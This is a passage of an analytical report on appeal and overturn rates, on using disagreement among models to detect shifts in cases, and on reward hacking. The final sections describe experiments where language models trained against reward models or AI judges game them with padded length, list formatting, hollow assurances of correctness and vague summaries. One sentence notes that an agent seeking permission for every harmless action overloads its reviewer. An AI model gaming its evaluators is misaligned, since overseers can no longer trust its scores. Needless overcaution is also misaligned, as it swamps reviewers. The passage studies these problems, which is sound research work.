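The 50% prediction has not held up well. Shavell showed that any success rate is possible if one side knows more than the other. For example, defendants who know they are likely to lose may settle, which leaves defendants with stronger cases at trial and lowers the plaintiffs' success rate. The prediction also strictly applies only in the limit where estimates become perfectly accurate and trials disappear. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to this limit because only about 1% of cases went to trial. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial, and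 Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two-thirds.

Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, supplied formal proofs that the original article lacked and confirmed that the 50% limit follows from the model's assumptions. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, tested the model's predictions about trial rates and success rates and found that the model fitted four of six types of case.

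The evidence for selection itself is much stronger, though whether it favors strong or weak cases varies. Klerman and Lee regard a study of medical malpractice by Studdert and Mello as perhaps the best test. Experts read the files of both settled and tried claims and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Of the claims they judged to involve an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others, so weaker claims were more likely to be tried. In thirteenth-century English prosecutions, stronger cases were less likely to settle. For a time, judges ignored settlements and asked juries for a verdict anyway, and juries convicted 82% of the defendants who had not settled, compared with 37% of those who had.

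Success rates can still provide some information. Siegelman and Donohue expected people who lost their jobs in a recession to bring weaker discrimination claims, because they were less likely to find other work. Plaintiffs' success rate at trial did fall in recessions.

In Priest and Klein's model, a dispute goes to trial only if the two parties fail to agree, but in most appeals inside an organisation, a refused applicant can appeal alone. Cases that both sides expect the applicant to win can therefore still reach appeal, so there is no particular reason to expect an overturn rate near 50%.

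### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers often require doctors to get their approval before they pay for a treatment, a requirement called prior authorization. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

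Reversals therefore affected about 9% of all refusals. The insurers' error rate was roughly 9% if every uncontested refusal was correct, and about 81% if uncontested refusals were wrong as often as contested ones. The appeal figures alone can't narrow this range. A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean that the insurer made a mistake, since KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document.

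The share of refusals that people appeal has risen from 7.5% in 2019. More than eight in ten appeals succeeded in every year from 2019 to 2024, whereas in the lender example the overturn rate collapsed when appealing became easier and people appealed weaker cases. The additional appeals to the insurers were therefore probably about as strong as the earlier ones, and most of the rise looks like people reasonably using their right to appeal. But the insurers may also have refused more valid requests or become more willing to reverse their decisions, and either could have hidden an increase in weak appeals.

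Insurers may behave strategically too. A company that refuses a valid request saves money unless somebody appeals, and nearly nine in ten refusals are never appealed. A high overturn rate could mean that insurers refuse valid requests deliberately, but it could equally mean that the original requests were missing paperwork. To tell these apart, someone would have to re-review a random sample of unappealed refusals, using only the documents the insurer had at the time.

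KFF's figures show no sign of a surge in appeals up to 2024, even though language models can draft an appeal letter in minutes, which should make appealing easier. The share of refusals that led to an appeal was 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024. However, the figures don't record how people wrote their appeals, and they end too early to show the effect of more recent models.

Comparisons between insurers or types of treatment are hard to interpret because the refusals differ. The table compares Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare, where the government requires approval for only a few services.

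| | Refusals that led to an appeal | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers (2024) | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, Kaiser only (2024) | 1.6% | 51.0% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment (2022) | 1.5% | 63.9% |
| Traditional Medicare, hospital outpatient services (2022) | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport (2022) | 19.6% | 26.3% |

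Within traditional Medicare, the service with the fewest appeals had the highest success rate, as we would expect if only people with strong cases appealed. Kaiser does not fit this pattern, with the lowest appeal rate and the lowest success rate of any large Medicare Advantage insurer. It generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may submit better requests or be less willing to contest a refusal.

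Since 2026, insurers have had to publish the shares of requests that they approve, refuse, and approve only after an appeal. Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers if reviewers overturn their refusals too often. An insurer could avoid such a penalty by refusing fewer valid requests. It could also reject more appeals, since it decides the first round itself, or make appealing so easy that many weak appeals come in.

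### How tennis players choose their challenges

In sport, researchers can check disputed decisions by measurement, whereas courts and insurers have to rely on judgment. In 2006, professional tennis introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that estimates where a ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. Players could challenge an official's call and get a Hawk-Eye ruling. They usually had two challenges per set and lost one only when the challenge failed.

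Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (2012), in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, worked out when a player should challenge. Let A be the amount by which a reversal would raise the player's chance of winning the match, and B the amount by which the loss of a challenge would lower it. The player should challenge if the probability of success is above

B/(A + B).

If a reversal is worth four percentage points and a challenge is worth one, the player should challenge whenever the chance of success exceeds 20%. The threshold falls as the point becomes more important, and also towards the end of a set, when an unused challenge is about to expire.

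Players behaved much like this, and their challenges succeeded less often at the moments when a doubtful challenge was most worth making. Overall, 38% of their 2,008 challenges succeeded, but the rate was 38.7% in regular games and 26.5% in tiebreaks, which decide a set. When one player led a game by 40–0, 56% of challenges succeeded, compared with 33% at 40–40.

Abramitzky and colleagues estimated that players captured 97% of the benefit that perfect strategy would have given them. If anything, they challenged too rarely. A player may also challenge to get a rest or to interrupt an opponent who is playing well, which would count as gaming. This seems to have been uncommon, because 92% of challenges concerned balls within 100 mm of the line, and a player who only wanted a rest could have challenged any call. The motive behind a particular close challenge remains unknown. *Perceptual uncertainty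 and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (Mather, 2008) notes that gamesmanship may contribute to disputes, but so must the basic difficulty of seeing where a fast ball lands.

### Officials who know that players can challenge

The players' choices also affected the officials. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026) uses Hawk-Eye records of every ball, including those nobody disputed, from before and after players gained the right to challenge.

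After the change, officials called more of the closest balls "in". For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls landing up to 20 mm inside, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials wanted to avoid mistaken "out" calls because they are more awkward to reverse. A mistaken "out" call stops play, so after reversing it the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

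Overall accuracy did not get worse. Within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is observational, and the matches without review came from only seven tournaments, nearly all of them earlier. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments with data from both periods, the shift towards "in" was smaller and no longer statistically significant. But during matches, officials became less likely to repeat the same type of mistake after a reversal.

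Like the Swiss loan officers, the tennis officials seem to have made different decisions because someone might check them. A change in the overturn rate may therefore reflect both which calls players dispute and which calls officials make. The rate is also a poor measure of the total number of mistakes. When players could challenge calls, officials got about 12.5 of every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line wrong, and challenges corrected only 3.4 of those 12.5.

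### Baseball's first season of challenges

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it crossed the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting the batter, catcher or pitcher challenge these calls, and an automated system makes the final ruling. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one each time a challenge fails.

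Baseball players challenged 10,557 ball-strike calls in the regular season and won 54% of the challenges, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59%, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) came close to concluding that batters should challenge more often, even though they win less often than catchers.

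They estimated how many runs each correction was worth and how many runs a team could expect to lose by having one fewer challenge. The rule has the same form as in tennis. In one game, Starling Marte let a called third strike stand with two runners on base. A reversal would have been worth 0.782 runs, and losing a challenge would have lowered his team's expected runs by 0.090, so a challenge was worthwhile if its chance of success was above 10.3%. In another game, Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first pitch with nobody on base. That correction was worth only 0.032 runs, so Lowe would have needed to be 72.6% sure for the challenge to be worthwhile.

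Pipping-Gamón and colleagues built a policy from games in the first half of the season and applied it to 983 later ones.

| Both teams, per game | Players' decisions | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Overturn rate | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 |

The policy recovers 18.5% more runs while losing more challenges. If teams adopted it next season, challenges would rise by a third and the overturn rate would drop by 11 points, with no gaming or change in umpiring. The gain is an estimate that treats the recorded pitches as fixed and relies on a model of how well players see them.

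The season's individual results show the same pattern. Among catchers with at least 75 challenges, J.T. Realmuto had the highest success rate, 81%. But William Contreras prevented the most runs, despite winning only 57% of his 185 challenges. Realmuto was not among the six leaders in runs prevented listed by the Associated Press.

The batters' lower success rate also has an innocent explanation. In Pipping-Gamón and colleagues' model, batters' decisions to challenge followed the true location of the pitch less closely than those of catchers and pitchers. Batters may have had a worse view or may have acted more impulsively, but the records don't show which.

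In 2026, the strike zone that umpires applied also moved towards the automated one, by more than earlier trends predicted (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026, *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*). After an overturned call, umpires tended to adjust their calls near the same edge of the zone for the rest of the game, but Lee and colleagues could not detect the adjustment in the next game. The league introduced challenges and a new definition of the strike zone at the same time, so the season's data can't show which one caused the overall shift.

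### Reports that banks file to protect themselves

Banks must tell the authorities about transactions they suspect involve money laundering or other crimes. These suspicious-activity reports are a form of escalation. An unnecessary report costs a bank little, but failing to file a necessary one can bring a large fine. In the model in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011), higher fines lead banks to report transactions that they find less suspicious, and the extra reports make it harder for investigators to find the important ones.

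Suppose, for example, that a bank has 100 transactions that each have a 20% chance of being money laundering and 900 that each have a 1% chance. A report costs $500, and the authorities eventually discover any laundering the bank fails to report. If the fine is $10,000, the bank reports transactions with a chance of laundering above 500/10,000, or 5%, so it sends 100 reports. If the fine is $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the bank reports all 1,000.

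If investigators have time for only 100 cases, and the reports don't reveal how suspicious the bank was, the higher fine reduces the number of laundering cases they find from 20 to about three. Similarly, if the lender's reviewers had time for only 100 of the 1,000 free appeals, they would reverse about 17 refusals instead of 80. An AI agent that asked permission for every harmless action could overload its reviewer in the same way.

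Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $5,000 would raise the threshold under the higher fine to 5.5%, and the bank would again report only the 100 most suspicious transactions.

American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury bureau that collects them. In October 2025, the network and the federal banking regulators tried to discourage unnecessary filing. They told banks that they need not file a report just because a transaction is close to $10,000, the level at which banks must report cash transactions, and that they need not document a decision not to file. This guidance reduces the work involved in not filing, whereas Takáts's fee would make filing more expensive.

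A bank that reports a customer it believes to be innocent, only to avoid a fine, is gaming, while one that reports a small but genuine suspicion is complying with the law. The number of filings includes both kinds of report, and it also rises when fraud increases or when better software finds more of it. A falling share of useful reports would fit Takáts's theory, but it could also mean that investigators had less time to follow them up. Investigators could learn more by examining a random sample of reports and a sample of the transactions that banks considered but did not report.

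## Can disagreement among models reveal a change in the cases?

Rising disagreement among models can be an early warning that the cases have changed, because models trained on the same data tend to differ most on cases unlike any in that data. A bank that starts lending to a new kind of customer may wait years to learn whether its ratings were right. If it uses an ensemble (several models that judge the same case), it can compare their answers the day an application arrives.

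### Why models diverge on unfamiliar cases

Suppose a bank trains two simple credit models on the same past loans. Each computes a score as w<sub>1</sub> × income + w<sub>2</sub> × freelance share, where freelance share is the proportion of income from freelance work. Training starts from random values of w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> and adjusts them until the scores fit the records. If every past borrower was salaried, the freelance share was always 0, so w<sub>2</sub> never affected a score and training never changed it. The finished models have the same w<sub>1</sub>, but w<sub>2</sub> might be 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. They then give every salaried applicant the same score but differ by one point on an applicant whose income is all freelance.

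Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives a general formula for linear models that have more weights than training cases. For a new case x, the variance of the models' predictions is

α² ‖Px‖².

Px is the part of the case that no combination of the training cases can reproduce, and α is the spread of the random starting values. Px is zero for a salaried applicant, so the models agree. But doubling α, which is a technical setting, would quadruple the variance for the same freelancers. The bank can therefore learn little from the amount of disagreement without comparing it to how much the same models disagree on familiar cases.

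Language models show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared models' predictions of the next piece of text and found more disagreement on chess games, chemical formulas, musical notation and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web pages. Disagreement also shrank as models grew, roughly in proportion to N<sup>−γ</sup>, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.118 and 0.200 for the public model families. At those values, models ten times as large would disagree 24% to 37% less about the same text. A firm that upgrades to larger models should therefore expect a lower disagreement rate even if its cases stay the same.

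### Ignorance and ambiguity

Researchers divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and is usually defined as uncertainty that more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself and would remain however much data the model had. It includes ambiguity and chance events, such as a sound firm losing its main customer next year.

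The standard way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. For a yes-or-no question where a model gives "yes" the probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes how to split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. Here is the calculation for two models that estimate the probability that a borrower will repay.

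| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

In the second and third rows, the average prediction is 50%, but the two models' predictions differ only in the third. Counting conflicting answers would obscure this difference. If each model drew its answer at random using its own probabilities, the two would disagree 50% of the time even in the second row, and 82% of the time in the third.

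A user can estimate from language models' answers alone whether uncertainty comes from ambiguity or from the models' limits. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats variation in one model's repeated answers as a sign of ambiguity, and differences in meaning between several models' answers as a sign of the models' limits. The paper warns that models with similar training data can agree with each other and still be wrong.

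### Where the split goes wrong

Young objects to the idea that more data removes epistemic uncertainty. Suppose freelancers repay either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and nothing in the records of salaried borrowers indicates which. Another million salaried loans wouldn't help the bank find out, but a few loans to freelancers soon would. The bank needs different data, but it can't tell from a single figure for epistemic uncertainty whether it needs different data or more of the same kind.

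An ensemble's disagreement may not reflect this ignorance at all. Young trained groups of eight small networks on a simulated version of the problem, in which the two possibilities were equally likely. The correct epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits, as in the last row of the table. But when a network has no way to determine which possibility holds, its safest prediction is 50%, and all eight learned to make it. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits, so almost all the uncertainty looked aleatoric. This result applies to models trained across many possible worlds. Models trained once on a single set of records are closer to the two credit models above, which diverge by an amount that depends on α.

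The calculation is also biased when there are few models and they are confident. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that a finite ensemble cannot produce some combinations of the two parts. Suppose two models assign default an average probability of 5%. The furthest apart they can be is 0% and 10%, which makes the epistemic part 0.05 bits and the aleatoric part 0.23. So at least 82% of the uncertainty will look like ambiguity or chance, whatever its real source. Ten models with the same average could have an epistemic part as high as 0.19 bits, because one could assign 50% and the other nine 0%.

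Christensen and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. The aleatoric part was often better at detecting types of image absent from the training data, which the epistemic part is supposed to detect. They also cite a 2024 study by Kahl and colleagues in which epistemic measures picked up disagreement among human annotators, although one would expect such disagreement to count as ambiguity.

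For language models, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a separate classifier trained to recognise ambiguous questions improved error prediction, even when the predictor already had every uncertainty measure in the study. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the epistemic measure has worked well in practice for detecting unfamiliar cases and misclassifications, but accepts that the two kinds of uncertainty are often hard to separate. Disagreement may therefore be good enough to pick out unusual files for a closer look, but not to establish that a file is unfamiliar rather than ambiguous.

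### From single cases to batches

A monitor has to judge a whole batch of cases to detect a shift. An early approach was the deep ensemble, in which developers train the same network several times from different random starting points and compare the results. Jiang and colleagues (2021) used disagreement between trained networks to estimate how well they would do on new data. Ginsberg and colleagues (2023) developed Detectron, a test that uses disagreement to detect harmful shifts. It retrains models to disagree on the new cases while still agreeing on the training data, so each check requires access to that data and another round of training.

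Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both requirements with a method called D3M. It doesn't need to know the right answers for the new cases either. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The developers train a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each case. The average of these gives the model's official answer.
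2. **Calibrate.** They draw a batch of m familiar cases that were not used in training and sample K alternative sets of answers from the plausible predictions. For each set they calculate the share of cases on which it differs from the official answers, and they record the largest share, φ. They repeat this for many batches, drawn with replacement, to obtain a collection Φ of maximum disagreement rates.
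3. **Deploy.** They calculate the same maximum, φ̃, for a batch of m new cases and raise an alarm if it is unusually high for the collection.

In symbols, if ȳ<sub>i</sub> is the official answer for case i and ŷ<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> is the answer in set k, then

φ = max<sub>k</sub> (1/m) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1{ŷ<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> ≠ ȳ<sub>i</sub>},

and the alarm sounds when φ̃ ≥ Quantile<sub>1−α</sub>(Φ). Here α is the false alarm rate that the developers will accept, unrelated to Young's α. Nguyen and colleagues used 5,000 sets of answers and 1,000 calibration batches. With α at 10%, the threshold is the value that 90% of the familiar batches stay below. A bank that tested one batch a week at this setting could expect about five false alarms a year even if its customers never changed.

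Calibration solves the problem with Young's formula because it compares the model's disagreement with its normal level. But D3M draws each alternative answer at random from the predicted probabilities, so a case on which the model is evenly split produces a conflicting answer half the time. A batch with more ambiguous cases than usual could therefore set off the alarm even if every case were a familiar type.

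### How often the alarm sounded

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to make models less accurate. The first test used a model trained on heart disease data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then applied it to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. The second used photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and from a later collection made to resemble it. The third used slides of lymph node tissue from different hospitals. The table shows how often D3M correctly raised an alarm.

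| Cases in the batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 cases, Detectron did better on heart disease (82%) and photographs (83%) and slightly worse on the slides (96%). A deep ensemble detected 64% of the changes on heart disease, 68% on photographs and 82% on the slides.

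These figures make D3M look somewhat better than it would in use. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly for their high detection rates, which a user couldn't do for a shift that hadn't happened yet. They also counted only training runs in which false alarms on familiar data stayed below 10%, and started new runs until ten qualified. A user could discard runs with too many false alarms in the same way. Even among the ten qualifying runs, the heart disease result for 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

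### Harmful and harmless shifts

Nguyen and colleagues define a shift as harmful if the model makes more errors on the new cases than on the old ones. If a bank attracts more large firms with excellent accounts, its case mix changes, but its model may be just as accurate as before. If an alarm went off at every such change, people would soon learn to ignore it.

Hospital records provided an example of each kind. The full data covered more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicted which patients would die within 14 days. In one test, the model was trained on earlier years and then applied to patients from 2018 to 2021. Its accuracy barely changed, although the death rate varied between 2.95% and 4.50% across half-years. D3M, set to allow 5% false alarms, seldom raised an alarm. In the other test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and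 then applied to groups that included patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Its accuracy fell as the share of older patients rose, and D3M raised the alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove limits on false and missed alarms, but for an idealised version of D3M. It handles only yes-or-no questions and searches every model that fits the familiar data well, where the real method takes random samples. The link between disagreement and error also requires three conditions:

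- The correct answer for any given case must be the same before and after the shift.
- The old and new cases must not be too far apart.
- Disagreement must rise by more than a minimum that depends on that distance and on the model's original error.

Even the idealised method fails if the original model is poorly trained. Many different models may then fit the familiar data equally well and already disagree about it. If they disagree no more on the new cases, the method is only about as likely to detect a harmful shift as to raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, however large the batch.

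The requirement that correct answers stay the same rules out concept shift, in which the correct answers change for the same inputs. If a downturn makes the same applicants riskier, the models still receive the same figures and make the same predictions, so they disagree as often as before. *Explanation Shift* (2023) notes that such changes can be understood only when new cases come with known outcomes. For a bank, that means waiting to see which loans default.

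### A changed population or a broken pipeline

Sometimes the records of the cases change while the cases stay the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them will probably leave. Recorded activity falls in the same way if the software fails to match some subscribers to their listening history and fills in zeros, but those subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

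Leest and colleagues ask how accurate the model is now, before anyone knows which subscribers have left, and show that the answer depends on the cause of the shift. They don't use disagreement among models. Importance weighting, a common method, gives more weight to past subscribers who resemble the current ones, which suits a change in the population. Optimal transport matches current records to past ones and carries over the past outcomes, which suits a fault in the records. The table shows each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

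| What changed | Assume no change in accuracy | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for one cause but does worse than no correction for the other. When both causes are present, neither method helps.

Their solution relies on the pipeline's logs, which can show how many matches failed or how old a set of figures was. They recreate the recorded fault in past data with known outcomes, then reweight that data to resemble the current population, using only variables that the fault did not affect. In the streaming example with missing data, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.112 when they assumed no change, 0.095 when they corrected only for the population change, 0.102 when they corrected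 only for the fault and 0.068 when they corrected for both.

The combined correction usually gave the best estimate, but for loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change in the F1 score was slightly more accurate (0.029 against 0.034). In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, the method also missed a sharp drop in accuracy in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left almost doubled. Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers had already identified them, so the results don't show how well the method would work on faults nobody has noticed.

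The simulation also showed that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, subscriber profile matching failed for a substantial share of customers, but fixing it would have barely improved accuracy. A change in how the software coded payment methods mattered more.

Falsified inputs resemble a pipeline fault more than a change in the population. When the loan officer described earlier understated a client's debts, the client's figures improved but the risk stayed the same, so the old link between figures and risk no longer held. That breaks D3M's assumption that the same case has the same correct answer. The false figures may also make an unusual client look ordinary, and the models could then agree more than they would have on the true figures. A pipeline log would show nothing wrong unless it kept every version of the data, as one of that bank's systems did.

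### Shifts that decisions provoke

A model's own decisions can change which cases arrive. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such shifts endogenous and those with outside causes, such as an ageing population, exogenous. The two often happen together, as *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, and ordinary shift detectors can't distinguish them.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that can reveal such a change, at least in simulations. In lending, it would work roughly like this. The bank divides applicants into groups by one feature, such as income. For the next 1,000 applications it ignores its model, approving everyone in some groups and refusing everyone in the others, and then it swaps the groups. If approvals attract similar applicants, the approved groups should grow, and the growth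 should shift to the other groups after the swap. A recession would also change who applies, but those changes would be unlikely to coincide with the bank's swap. The test compares the first and last 100 cases of each period to see whether cases that received the right answer became more common relative to those that received the wrong one.

The test detected strong feedback reliably, and sudden outside shifts rarely caused errors unless they came more often than the swaps. In simulations without feedback, its false positive rate ranged from 0% to 20%, which is high for a test with a nominal significance level of 1%. It worked well on real loan applications to which Gower-Winter and colleagues had added artificial feedback, but failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. The researchers had no real dataset with known feedback to try it on.

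The practical objection to random decisions is that the bank would have to make wrong decisions on purpose, including loans it expects to lose money on. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) argues that an organisation can identify the effects of predictions without making random decisions if it records what its model predicted. A policy change can also serve as an experiment, as the tighter cut-off for consumer loans did in January 2009.

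Even when a bank's decisions clearly caused a shift in its applications, the applicants may be honest. If a bank starts approving freelancers, more freelancers will hear about it and apply, with accurate figures. If applicants learn that the model favours low debts, some will leave debts off the form. Either response could change the mix of applications and set off an alarm, and a test like Gower-Winter and colleagues' would link both to the bank's decisions. To tell them apart, the bank would have to check a sample of the declared figures against payslips and credit records.

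## Can disagreement among models reveal gaming?

Disagreement among models can expose an answer that exploits a flaw in one of them, because the others will score the answer lower, but it can't expose an answer that exploits a flaw they all share. This matters because developers increasingly use models to score the work of other models, and then train the scored models to get high scores.

### Reward models and AI judges

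A reward model scores answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and it learns to score the preferred answer higher. An AI judge does similar work without this special training. Developers ask a general language model to grade an answer or choose the better of two. In either case, the model that writes the answers is the maker and the model that scores them is the checker.

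The scores can influence the maker's output in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the maker writes n answers to a question and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the maker so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Both methods favour anything that raises the score, including the checker's mistakes. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the work, whether or not the maker intends to deceive. For example, if a maker writes 32 equally good answers, best-of-32 selection will pick the one that the checker overrates most.

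Suppose a judge gives two undeserved points to any answer with a confident tone. A maker trained on its scores will learn to sound confident. A second judge without this weakness will score the same answers two points lower, and that gap is a warning. Averaging the two scores also reduces the error to one point. But if both judges add the two undeserved points, there is no gap, and the average is still two points too high.

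### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how well groups of reward models resist this. They pretrained a language model on general text five times, changing only the random seed. They then turned each of the five into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three model sizes.

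On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones picked the summary that people preferred 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining chose different favourites from 16 candidate summaries more than half the time. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a maker against one reward model, the models disagreed more about how to rank its answers, as one would hope if disagreement is to reveal gaming. The increase was largest between models with different pretraining.

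Averaging the scores of several reward models also helped. In best-of-n selection for summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat the maker's usual output 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model that had not seen those preferences found more reward hacking in the makers trained by reinforcement learning.

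The maker could still exploit weaknesses in the five-model ensembles. After reinforcement learning, its summaries of Reddit posts were twice as long as before, although people had preferred only slightly longer summaries in the training data. On a second task, answering users' questions, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the training data. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

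Makers trained against individual reward models in the ensemble learned similar tricks, so the other reward models would not have penalised them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the answers far from anything in the preference data, where every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong way. Disagreement is often a useful sign that a case is unfamiliar, but the models agreed about these unfamiliar cases.

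### More judges with the same flaw

The same problem appeared in later experiments with judges from different developers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics without showing it the right answers. An evaluator read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward depended on the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". At first, with the model evaluating its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%.

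When training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct or with the same answer repeated over and over. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators, the model itself and three from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again because the maker found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which a judge passed more and more solutions while their accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also accepted the faulty solutions.

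In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) treat reward models as random draws from a population, such as all the models that one training procedure might produce. They prove that as an ensemble grows, the true quality of a maker trained on its average approaches that of a maker trained on the population's average. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models. If the population's errors cancel out, the maker ends up as good as one trained on true quality. But if the population favors long answers, a larger ensemble only reproduces that preference more faithfully.

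### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show exactly which errors an average removes and which ones disagreement can detect. In the simplest version of their model, judge j's error on an answer is

e<sub>j</sub> = c + u<sub>j</sub>.

The shared error c is the same for every judge, while the individual error u<sub>j</sub> belongs to one judge and is independent of everyone else's. Both average zero over the possible answers to a question. With J judges, the error of the panel's average score has variance

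Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Averaging divides the individual part by J but leaves the shared part untouched. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's average. Its expected value is

((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

The shared error does not appear in this formula because adding the same amount to every score changes the average but not the differences between the judges' scores. Here are two panels of four judges.

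| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error | 0 | 2 |
| Variance of individual error | 4 | 1 |
| Error variance of a single judge | 4 | 3 |
| Expected disagreement | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error variance of the panel's average | 1 | 2.25 |

Panel 2's average score has more than twice the error variance of panel 1's, because its judges' mistakes don't cancel out. This is true even though its judges disagree only a quarter as much and each is more accurate than a judge on panel 1. A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would therefore get the less accurate average score.

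The effective number of judges expresses this as a head count. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then

J<sub>eff</sub> = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Panel 1's four judges (ρ = 0) are equivalent to four independent judges, while Panel 2's four (ρ = 2/3) are equivalent to only 1.33. Adding more such judges to Panel 2 could never raise that number above 1.5 or bring the error variance of their average below 2.

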